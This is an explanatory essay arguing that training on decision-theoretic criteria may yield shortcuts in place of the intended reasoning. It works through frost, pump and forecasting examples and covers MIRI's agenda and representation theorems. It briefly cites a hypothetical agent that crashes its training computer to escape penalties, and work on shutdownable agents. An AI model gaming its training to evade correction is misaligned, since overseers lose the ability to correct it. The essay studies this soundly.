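# Why training on a decision-theoretic criterion may not instill the reasoning behind it

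## Decision criteria, training, and the claim at issue

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out its textbook model, in which an agent has one function that gives a probability to each way the world might be and another that gives a value to it. Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having a programmer write out the rules. Researchers can turn a standard from decision theory into a training score, so that a system scores better the closer its choices or stated probabilities come to the standard. Systems trained this way can score very well, but that does not show that they reason as the theory describes, because the score depends only on their outputs, and many different computations lead to the same outputs.

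### The standards

A fruit grower hears that frost may come tonight. Covering the trees costs $200, and frost would destroy $1,000 worth of blossom on uncovered trees. If the grower puts the chance of frost at 30%, leaving the trees uncovered has an expected loss of 0.3 × $1,000 = $300, while covering them loses $200 whatever happens, so the grower should cover them. The two options break even at a 20% chance of frost. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In this example, dollars stand in for value. Maximizing expected utility means taking the action with the largest sum.

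The theory also suggests a way to reach the answer, by forming a belief about the frost, weighing the costs, and comparing the two. A criterion's intended computation is the series of steps it describes. Philosophers mostly use expected utility to judge whether a choice is rational, and for that purpose it matters little how the chooser arrived at it. People who build a decision-maker have more reason to care how it chooses, because they will have to rely on it in cases they never checked.

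A forecaster is calibrated if frost follows on 30% of the nights when it forecasts a 30% chance, on 80% of the nights when it forecasts an 80% chance, and so on. Calibration is a property of a long record, but training needs a score for each forecast. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and lower is better. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of frost and reports 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 0% would raise it to 0.30. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper.

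The grower is uncertain about frost because of missing information, but a person can have all the information and still be uncertain. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly roundabout device, that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which machine is in the box and still have no idea where the ball will come out, because tracing the mechanism would take too long. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its own beliefs. The digits of pi, an example used in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized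 Reviews* (Soares, 2016), are a clearer case. Arithmetic determines every digit, yet a person who has seen many of them and cannot compute a very late one can reasonably consider it as likely to be a 5 as a 3.

A decision-theoretic criterion is any formal standard of these kinds, for choices or for probabilities, that a researcher can turn into a training score.

### How a network learns from a score

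A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, often billions of them. Training starts with weights that are more or less random. The training program draws a case, say one night's weather readings together with the cost of covering and the value of the crop, and runs the network on it. A loss function, such as the squared error of a frost probability, turns the output into a number that is low for good outputs and high for bad ones. The program then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇ℓ(f(x; θ), x), where θ is the weights, x the case, f(x; θ) the output, ℓ the loss and η the step size. The program repeats this with new cases, perhaps millions of times.

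The training distribution is the range of cases the program draws from, together with their frequencies. Cases that are absent from it or very rare in it are off-distribution. Training can change every weight in the network, but only according to how the change affects the output. Two networks with the same outputs therefore get the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

Suppose that on every night in the training data, covering costs $200 and the crop is worth $1,000, so the right choice is to cover when the chance of frost is above 20%. Suppose also that in this valley the chance of frost depends on the temperature at dusk, and rises to 20% when that temperature falls to 4°C. A network that has learned "cover if dusk is colder than 4°C" will make every choice correctly without estimating the chance of frost or weighing costs. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that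 it gives the criterion's answers on training cases without computing what the criterion computes. If the grower plants a crop worth $4,000 next year, the break-even chance drops to 5%, but the shortcut will still leave the trees uncovered on nights when the chance of frost is between 5% and 20%.

### The agent foundations agenda

The worry developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called for formal accounts of good reasoning under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", which covered four topics, including decision theory and logical uncertainty. They argued that good behaviour in tests is not enough to justify trust in a very capable system. One of their examples, which Bird and Layzell described in 2002, is a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation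 and selection. Its task was to evolve an oscillating circuit, but it turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The circuit met the criterion, though presumably it would have failed without those computers.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise statement of the problem a system is meant to solve and an explanation of why that particular system can be expected to solve it. Their example was computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can build that tree, but a programmer who has the description knows what a practical chess heuristic should approximate.

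Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that no complete description of good decision-making exists. The rule "work out what would happen under each action and take the best" is incomplete because it doesn't define "would happen". Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the academic standard, counts only what an action causes. It holds fixed some probability p that the other program cooperates, values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, and so recommends defection. Both programs then defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a flaw in the theory, while many decision theorists hold that defection is still rational. Anyone who includes "good decisions" in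 a training score therefore takes a side in this dispute.

Nobody could run these ideals directly. One hope was that they might serve as criteria for learning systems to optimize. The closest the 2014 agenda comes to this is a remark about delegation: designers who understand ideal Bayesian inference (revising probabilities on new evidence by Bayes' rule) might set a highly intelligent system the task of developing better and better approximations to it. Designers without probability theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have a hard time telling whether they had got any. Soares later defended the work in similar terms. Real systems will run on heuristics, but a heuristic that approximates something unworkable probably will not work well either. (MIRI's own standard for reasoning under logical uncertainty, the logical induction criterion,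 came out the same year.)

Arbital, a site that explains mathematics and AI alignment, makes this hope more concrete in its article *Learning and logic*. The article proposes sampling logical sentences, having a learner guess whether each is true, and using a log score to adjust the learner so that it gives the correct answer more probability. It also points out a problem with this method, which is that training can use only fairly simple sentences. A learner's opinion would be useful mostly on the hard ones.

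Criteria of this kind are still used as training targets. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. He proves that this condition, together with some others, makes an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is, and he argues that such an agent would let people shut it down. The proof assumes an agent that satisfies these conditions and does not show that training would produce one.

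Researchers never quite agreed on what the agenda was for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four different defences of it, the most modest being that it sheds some light on topics relevant to safety. The two most ambitious have different requirements. Building an agent from a theory requires a single design that people understand, while predicting agents in general requires a theory that covers any system, including opaque ones. Writing expected utility into a loss function produces a network whose workings nobody specified, so understanding it requires the more general theory, even though the researcher seems to be building an agent from a theory. MIRI said it preferred to avoid that situation, and its *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* favours "precisely specified decision algorithms, not genetic algorithms".

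Opinion on the agenda is still divided. An early contributor to agent foundations wrote in August 2026 that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems now under development, in a comment on *What just happened*, a retrospective of the alignment field. Another commenter answered a similar doubt by pointing out that expected utility theory, too, would have looked impossibly simple before anyone found it.

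### Top-level and subsystem reasoning

In 2017, Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, distinguished top-level reasoning from subsystem reasoning. Top-level reasoning is reasoning that a system does in a way its designers understand, for instance by a well-understood algorithm. Subsystem reasoning is reasoning that the top level produces and that the designers do not, by default, understand as an algorithm. Taylor's first example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its top level consists of tree search (exploring many possible continuations to see which moves tend to win), self-play and gradient descent. Its subsystem reasoning is whatever happens inside the policy network, the part that suggests moves. This might include some kind of prediction of what a move will lead to, though nobody programmed that in and Taylor did not claim to know whether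 it was there.

A criterion in a loss function belongs to the top level. Even if its designers understand it perfectly, the subsystem still makes the decisions. By Taylor's account, this mattered little in AlphaGo because the search and self-play explain most of the program's strength. The rules of Go determine who wins from a given position under perfect play, but working that out would take far too much computation. The search handles this logical uncertainty without any formal theory of it. MIRI's concern, as Taylor reconstructed it, was about later systems in which the subsystem would do most of the planning, in pursuit of a goal the designers had not chosen.

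Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, drew a related contrast in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). The foundation had given MIRI a grant despite strong reservations about its research. In the most common approaches to AI, Dewey wrote, a system learns its decision method implicitly while approximating some function, such as a reward-maximizing policy or a model of the world. He preferred to train systems directly on how to reason, so that their reasoning matches human demonstrations or people approve of it. A very harmful decision would then have to emerge from a series of steps that people endorse. He thought there was roughly a 75% chance that research of this sort was more promising than MIRI's, and about a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's programme would significantly help researchers build aligned AI.

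Dewey's argument applies only if people can become confident that the system is really learning to reason in the approved way. When their evidence is reasoning the system has written down, that evidence is another of the system's outputs.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in the comments that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must handle logical uncertainty as well as the ordinary kind. He expected that people would need a broad understanding of how it does so to keep the optimization inside the system pointed at the operators' objectives. That was why MIRI studied logical uncertainty, not because it had one particular accident in mind. Without that understanding, he argued, designers would fall back on guesswork and trial and error, and he thought solutions would be particularly hard to improvise late in development. The two men are closer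 on the point at issue than their percentages suggest, since both wanted grounds for confidence in how a system reasons and neither proposed to get them from a good training score.

Benson-Tilsen's *Desiderata for decision theory* lists criteria for optimal decisions separately from criteria for philosophically sound ones. An agent meets the first set by getting highly valued outcomes in as many settings as possible. The second set requires that an analyst be able to describe accurately whether the agent acts for reasons that people would endorse. A training score measures outcomes in a sample of settings, which is part of the first set.

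### The argument

The claim at issue rests on three premises.

1. Training scores a network's outputs on cases sampled from the training distribution.
2. Several different computations, the intended one among them, give the same outputs on those cases.
3. Some of these computations give different outputs on other cases.
4. Therefore success in training does not show which of them the network has learned, and a network trained on a decision-theoretic criterion may not have learned the reasoning behind it.

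Premise 1 describes the procedure. Premises 2 and 3 are mathematical and need no experiment, as long as they concern which computations exist. A finite set of cases does not determine a function on the cases outside it. A lookup table that stores the correct choice for every night in the grower's records, and answers "leave them bare" for any other night, has a perfect training score but would fail badly in a cold spring. Premise 3 includes the word "some" because two computations can also agree everywhere, as two methods of long multiplication do, and then their difference never shows in behaviour.

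It is an empirical question which of the possible computations gradient descent finds. A network may be too small to hold the lookup table, or the intended computation may be the easiest one to reach. The early evidence was anecdotal. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell the story of an army network that was meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They call the story a parable, and it should not count for much. They also report a first-hand account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, which is better evidence. His laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days, and a classifier sorted the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

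Cases where a shortcut and the criterion disagree may or may not come up in use, which is also an empirical question, but there is some reason to expect them. Benson-Tilsen imagines an agent that can crash the computer it is training on. The crash ends the run before any penalty arrives, so training never discourages the actions that cause it, and the data omit the outcomes that were bad enough to stop the recording. More generally, MIRI wanted a theory of decisions for situations that programmers had not foreseen, and programmers are unlikely to have put many of those in the training set. The same argument applies to a network that learns to name birds, but less depends on how that network handles unforeseen cases.

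The conclusion is that training on a decision-theoretic criterion "may not" instill the reasoning behind it. The stronger claim that it "cannot" would also require that training never settles on the intended computation, which the three premises don't support. The premises also don't establish how likely shortcuts are. They could be the usual result of such training or a rare one, depending on the network, the training method and the variety of the cases.

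## What a training loss fixes and what it leaves open

An equation makes the first premise of the argument exact. Let D(x) be the frequency of case x in the training distribution. With f(x) for the network's output and ℓ for the loss, as before, the expected loss is an average over that distribution:

L(f) = Σ D(x) · ℓ(f(x), x)

The sum runs over all possible cases, but a case outside the training distribution has D(x) = 0 and adds nothing, whatever the network outputs on it. Two networks therefore have the same expected loss if their outputs match wherever D(x) is above zero.

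Networks with the same training loss may still differ in two ways. They may compute different functions that agree on the training cases but give different outputs on others, and testing one of those other cases would reveal the difference. Or they may compute the same function by different steps, as two methods of long multiplication do, and then no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

Developers often add a regularization term to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) includes such a term in its general formula for machine learning. A penalty on large weights can give two networks with identical outputs different losses, but it favours the network with smaller weights, which may not perform the intended computation.

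### Different functions with the same loss

A controller watches a pump and can shut it down when a leak seems likely. Shutting down a sound pump costs a, and leaving a leaking pump running costs b. Shutting down a leaking pump or leaving a sound one running costs nothing, whereas the fruit grower paid for covering the trees on any night. The controller receives a, b and the probability p of a leak, then either acts (shuts the pump down) or holds (leaves it running).

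Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. The expected cost of holding is pb. The expected-utility rule is to act when (1 − p)a is no more than pb, which rearranges to

p ≥ a/(a + b).

Suppose training uses three cost pairs (a, b) equally often, namely (10, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 10), with p spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. The thresholds for the three pairs are 0.909, 0.5 and 0.091. The correct choice is always to hold at (10, 1), where p is always below the threshold, and always to act at (1, 10), where p is always above it. The choice depends on p only at (1, 1).

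A much cruder rule gives the same choices: avoid the error with the larger loss, and if the losses are equal, act when p is at least 0.5. This rule and the expected-utility rule both have an average loss of 0.433 on the training cases, the lowest possible. More test cases from the same distribution would not distinguish them either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when, as here, it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper reports that such predictors behaved very differently in deployment, with examples from fields including medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

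The two rules lead to different actions when acting without a leak costs 2 and missing a leak costs 3. If the probability of a leak is p = 0.3, acting has an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and holding has an expected cost of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The right choice is to hold, because p is below the threshold of 0.4. A controller that follows the shortcut acts, because missing a leak is the more costly error.

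To expose the shortcut, training must include cases where the more serious error is unlikely enough to be worth risking. If p stays between 0.1 and 0.9, this requires pairs in which one error is less than nine times as bad as the other. The training pairs have a ratio of ten to one, just above that limit. Widening the range of p would also work. The table shows how much correction various additions would provide.

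| Added training cases | Where the shortcut errs | Share of added cases | Largest extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8), p from 0.1 to 0.9 | p below 0.111 | 1.4% | 0.1 |
| (1, 3), p from 0.1 to 0.9 | p below 0.25 | 19% | 0.6 |
| (2, 3), p from 0.1 to 0.9 | p below 0.4 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| (1, 10), p from 0 to 0.1 | p below 0.091 | 91% | 1.0 |

Adding the pair (1, 8) would barely affect the shortcut. Adding (2, 3) would rule it out, but would not rule out a patched version that uses a threshold of 0.4 for that pair and the old rule for everything else. At costs (3, 2) and p = 0.8, the decision under the patched rule is to hold, which has an expected cost of 1.6, whereas acting has an expected cost of 0.6.

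A wrong rule can be nearly right. For example, a controller could act when p is at least 0.5 + 0.45 × log₁₀(a/b), a formula with no basis in decision theory. This rule makes no errors on the original three pairs. At (2, 3) its threshold is 0.421 instead of 0.4, so it errs only when p is between the two, and it never loses more than about 0.1. A perfect training score is compatible with this rule, the crude shortcut and the correct rule, so it doesn't show how large the errors will be elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases a measure of this underspecification on the number of ways to fit the training data that lead to different predictions off-distribution.

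Maier and colleagues name the belief that leads people to overlook all this. They call it the Objective Satisfaction Assumption: that the trained model minimizes the loss over the cases it will really meet. It can fail because the network is too small to represent the best function, because training stops before finding the best weights, or because the training sample differs from the world. The pump controller has only the last of these problems. Its training went perfectly, on a sample without (2, 3) in it. (A later section takes up which of the rules that fit a sample training tends to favour.)

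### One function, different steps

Maier and colleagues also describe an ideal case, with unlimited capacity and computing power and a training distribution identical to the real one. The loss would then entirely determine the model's behaviour, but not how the model produces it.

A controller could follow the pump rule in several ways. It might calculate (1 − p)a and pb and compare them. It might compare p with a/(a + b). It might compare the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with ln a − ln b, without calculating any expected cost. Or it might look up the answer in a table. Apart from rounding, all four methods give the same choice for every p strictly between 0 and 1 and every pair of positive costs.

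The first of these is plainly the intended computation, unlike the table. The controller that uses logarithms is harder to classify, but it still takes a belief, weighs it against the costs and compares, so excluding it for its choice of units would be pedantic. The intended computation is better understood as a family of procedures with a somewhat vague boundary.

Trained networks can compute the same function through different internal steps. If a network has two stages and computes f(x) = g₂(g₁(x)), any reversible change to the first stage's output leaves f unchanged as long as the second stage undoes it. For example, the first stage can double a number and the second can halve it. *Learning the identity* (2026) examines networks trained to return their input unchanged. The simplest solution is for each stage to do nothing, but in the settings studied, the networks could instead learn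 a first stage that altered the input and a second that restored it. When the noise in the training targets was stronger in some directions than in others, this happened even with a regularization term that favoured the do-nothing solution.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. The first is a small network from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed pictures by choosing which ones to develop further. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by gradient descent to reproduce the first one's picture. Because every hidden unit also has a value at each pixel, they could display each unit's activity as an image. Many of the images from the Picbreeder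 network showed recognizable parts or regularities of the skull, while those from the trained network were a disorganized patchwork. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network made the skull's mouth open smoothly, but few weight changes in the trained network had a similarly coherent effect.

The experiment concerns single pictures, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that every network trained by gradient descent ends up disorganized. But one pair of networks with the same outputs and different internal steps is enough to show that the second gap exists in practice.

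### Choosing as if

Decision theorists met the same gap long before anyone trained networks on their criteria. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem about preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. The theorem applies to an agent that meets four conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two lotteries. Its rankings must be transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change which it prefers. Its preferences must also be continuous, which means no outcome is so bad that the agent would reject even the smallest chance of it regardless of what it could gain. If an agent meets these conditions, there is a utility function u such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

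Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities as well. In Savage's framework an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. If preferences between acts meet a longer list of conditions, there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) > Σ p(s) · u(g(s)),

where the sums run over the states s.

A chooser's coherence doesn't show that it has p and u somewhere inside it, and Meacham and Weisberg (2011) explain why in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. They remark that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it remains a machine. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged.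 He now wants Irene Adler in danger but still chooses what keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because it takes only his preferences as input. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that such a representation reveals little about the agent's actual decision-making algorithm.

Two pump controllers can make the same choices while assigning different probabilities to a leak. Suppose the first assigns a probability of 0.3 and uses the real costs. The second assigns 0.5, but counts a needless shutdown at 1.4 times its real cost and a missed leak at 0.6 times. If a needless shutdown costs 2 and a missed leak costs 3, the first controller calculates an expected cost of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for shutting down and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for leaving the pump running. The second gets the same results from 0.5 × 2.8 and 0.5 × 1.8. The two agree at every other pair of costs too, so their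 choices cannot show which probability each one uses, although they would report different probabilities if asked for the chance of a leak.

This is a simple instance of a general construction in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, which moves differences in belief into the utilities while keeping every preference fixed. Lyle Zynda had already shown in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that preferences that fit a probability function also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if one changes the rule for combining them with utilities. Some of these alternatives change only the notation. For example, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* counts a belief of 0.3 as the same belief when it is recorded as 3 on a scale of 0 to 10. On that account, the controller with a belief of 0.5 and distorted costs differs in more than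 notation.

At costs (2, 3), a controller that follows the shortcut acts even if p is 0.001, accepting an almost certain loss of 2 to avoid one chance in a thousand of losing 3. It would also act at any smaller p. No utility function that ranks losing nothing above losing 2 fits this pattern, because the pattern violates the continuity condition. Yet on the three training pairs, the controller chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would. An observer with only the training record could describe it as one, and would be wrong about its choices at costs missing from that record.

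Economists have good reason to be mostly content with "as if" descriptions. Milton Friedman's example was an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the best angles and could calculate them instantly. Nobody thinks he does calculate them, but the description predicts his shots well because a player who could not reach roughly the same results would not be an expert. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this way of reading decision theory. People choose by habit, impulse or long deliberation, and researchers have successfully applied the theory to rats and pigeons. If "preference" only summarizes choices, one theory covers every consistent chooser, whatever its psychology. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, takes a similar view of language models and proposes calling the probabilities in Savage's theorem the model's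 beliefs.

This defence requires consistency, which a training score does not establish off-distribution. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, and Friedman held that a statement of where the formula works is an essential part of the hypothesis. An "as if" description of a trained network needs such a statement too. For the pump controller, the statement would be "at these three cost pairs, with p between 0.1 and 0.9".

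### The lookup-table machine

The table in the pump example is a version of a well-known thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say. In his example, programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store them in a machine. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the interrogator types again, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness in its answers belongs to the programmers.

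Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, and that some ways of producing the right output do not count as intelligence. He did not require a system to work as people do. He thought Martians with quite different internal processing could be fully intelligent, and that it would be chauvinism to deny it.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimated that an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is, which a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. This is a fair point about concepts, but it does little to help anyone assess a real system. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no memorizing machine can pass Turing's test, in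 which a judge tries to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. If that is right, passing the test is evidence against memorization.

The strength of the size objection depends on the problem. If the pump's costs are whole numbers from 1 to 100 and p has two decimal places, there are 100 × 100 × 101 = 1,010,000 cases. At one bit each, the complete table takes up about 126 kilobytes, so a small network might well store much of it. But a decision with ten actions and ten outcomes, where each combination has a whole-number value from 1 to 100, has 10²⁰⁰ versions even with the probabilities fixed. No network can store an answer for each. Size therefore rules out Block's machine for most interesting decisions, but it does not rule out a shortcut such as "avoid the dearer error", which is a short rule that takes up hardly any space.

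Block considered an objection that the definition could be amended, so that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He replied that anyone who adds this condition has conceded the argument, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system.

### Whether the remaining difference matters

Many philosophers would not concede that a controller must calculate expected costs to weigh them. Suppose that two controllers make the same choice at every cost pair and every belief, including those nobody will ever try, but only one calculates expected costs. If someone insists that only this one "really" weighs the costs, yet expects nothing to go differently as a result, the distinction seems pointless.

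Dispositional accounts of belief turn this suspicion into a theory. On these accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone with an extravert's dispositions, and the wiring behind them makes no difference to whether the person is one. On a purely behavioural version of the view, even a block of balsa wood that always reacted like a person with a certain belief would have that belief. (Schwitzgebel's own version also includes dispositions to conscious experience, and for systems that may lack it he proposes a separate term, belief*.)

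His best argument is that we talk about what our friends believe because we want to know what they would do, feel and infer. If we reserved "belief" for one kind of internal architecture, we would need another word for what all systems with the same dispositions have in common, and everyone would soon use that word instead. The same argument applies to reasoning by expected utility. An owner who wants a controller that weighs costs seems to want one that makes the right choices as costs vary.

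Some philosophers apply this to Block's machine as well. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The dispositional view does not justify the shortcut. A controller that acts at (2, 3) with p = 0.3 lacks the dispositions of something that believes 0.3 and weighs the costs, so a dispositionalist can rule it out without examining its internals. Schwitzgebel requires the relevant pattern to hold robustly across a wide range of situations, a much stricter standard than a low training loss. On this view, a system with the right dispositions has the belief and weighs the costs by definition, but a low training loss still does not guarantee those dispositions.

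It also relies heavily on the word "every". An inspector could run the small pump controller through all 1,010,000 cases and would then not need to know how it worked. With 10²⁰⁰ cases, the inspector has to generalize from a sample and needs some reason to expect the untested cases to turn out the same way. Knowing the controller's steps can provide that reason. If the controller multiplies (1 − p) by a and p by b and compares the results, it will choose correctly at untested costs, as far as its arithmetic is reliable. This is consistent with Schwitzgebel's view that we care about architecture insofar as it supports the dispositions we care about.

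Behaviour remains indispensable even so. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that examining a language model's internal states will not tell us whether it believes a statement or merely accepts it for present purposes. What separates the two is that acceptance shifts with the practical stakes and belief responds only to evidence, so a researcher has to vary the stakes and watch. In the pump example that would mean changing a and b, keeping the evidence of a leak fixed, and checking that the reported p stays where it was. (Tests that alter a network's internal states directly are the subject of a later section.)

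Even if the controllers make the same choice in every case, an owner would notice differences between them. They need different amounts of memory and time, and they fail differently. A fault in one memory cell of the lookup table changes the choice in a single case, so an inspector who tries a few dozen cases will almost certainly miss it. A fault in the multiplication spoils choices across the whole range of costs and is easy to catch. The number of tests needed therefore depends on how the controller computes its choices.

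The largest difference appears when somebody modifies the system, as developers of neural networks constantly do. Suppose the owner discovers that every needless shutdown costs 1 more than the records show. The correct threshold is now (a + 1)/(a + 1 + b). A developer retrains two controllers, but only on pumps with recorded costs of (1, 1), where the threshold has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. One controller adds an adjustable number c to a before comparing expected costs. Retraining moves c from 0 to 1, and its threshold at (2, 3) rises to the correct 0.5 without a single example. The other keeps a separate threshold for each cost pair, so it changes its entry for (1, 1) and still uses 0.4 at (2, 3). With p = 0.45 it acts, at an expected cost of 0.55 × 3 = 1.65, when holding would cost 1.35. Before the retraining no test case could have told the two apart. They had the same loss but different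 gradients, because the steps in between determine how the output responds to each weight. (Had the extra cost applied only to the (1, 1) pumps, the controller with separate thresholds would have come out ahead.)

A dispositionalist can reasonably answer that reactions to damage and retraining are dispositions too. But then the two controllers never had the same dispositions, because the difference in their computations made them react differently to damage and retraining.

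*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) shows the effect in real networks. It compares networks that compute y = |x|, some built by hand so that one mechanism serves both positive and negative inputs, and others trained from scratch. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained each network on positive numbers only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, and measured how its outputs for negative numbers changed. The hand-built networks kept the original function substantially better, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images. Fresh networks trained to copy the internal organization of the better ones also forgot less, which suggests that the organization was the cause. Retraining broke even the hand-built networks when the new slope was too far from the old one. The networks were very small, and the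 well-organized ones came from hand design or from people breeding pictures, so the results leave open how much such differences matter in large models.

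## How a forecaster can pass a calibration test without understanding

The pump controller received the probability of a leak as an input, but many systems have to produce their own probabilities. Calibration is a common check on these probabilities, and a forecaster can pass it perfectly while knowing almost nothing about its subject.

### What calibration leaves out

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. One forecaster says 0.5 every day. It rains on half of those days, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.5² = 0.25. Another forecaster says 0.9 on 50 of the days and 0.1 on the other 50. It rains on 45 days in the first group and 5 in the second, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

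To see where the difference comes from, group the days by forecast. Let w(p) be the share of days with forecast p, r(p) the share of those days on which it rained, and r the share of all days on which it rained. Then

Brier score = Σ w(p) · (p − r(p))² − Σ w(p) · (r(p) − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which is large when some groups are much wetter than others. The last term is the base-rate uncertainty, and it depends only on the weather.

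| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sorts the days, says 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Same sorting, says 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Same sorting, says 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The forecaster who says 1 and 0 is overconfident but still much more useful than the calibrated one who always says 0.5. The forecaster in the last row has the numbers the wrong way round and scores worst of all. Yet anyone with a record of those forecasts and the weather that followed could turn them into excellent ones without knowing any meteorology, by looking up how often it rained on past days with the same forecast and announcing that share instead. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that in the long run this procedure scores as well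 as the original forecaster's sorting of days allows. They locate a forecaster's expertise in that sorting.

Good resolution doesn't establish understanding either. Suppose a training archive combines equal numbers of records from a wet station, where it rains on 90% of days, and a dry one, where it rains on 10%. The wet station recorded temperatures to a tenth of a degree and the dry station in whole degrees. A network that forecasts 0.9 when the temperature has a decimal point, and 0.1 otherwise, is calibrated on the archive and has a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the skilled forecaster's. If the dry station then gets a thermometer that records tenths of a degree, the network will forecast 0.9 there every day, although it still rains on only 10% of days, and its Brier score at that station will be 0.73.

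Calibration is still useful because it makes forecasts safe to take at face value. Suppose someone always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast. Their regret is how much more they could have gained, on average, with some other fixed rule for turning forecasts into actions. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts are calibrated in the long run exactly when this regret goes to zero for every decision-maker with bounded utilities.

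But a forecaster can have vanishing regret and still give nearly useless forecasts. If the first two forecasters in the table were predicting frost for the fruit grower, the one who always forecasts 0.5 would lead the grower to cover the trees every night, at a cost of $200 a night. With forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, the grower would cover the trees on half the nights and accept an expected loss of $100 on the others, for an average of $150 a night. The grower could not gain by reinterpreting either set of forecasts, though the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are worth $50 a night more.

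### Calibrated on any sequence

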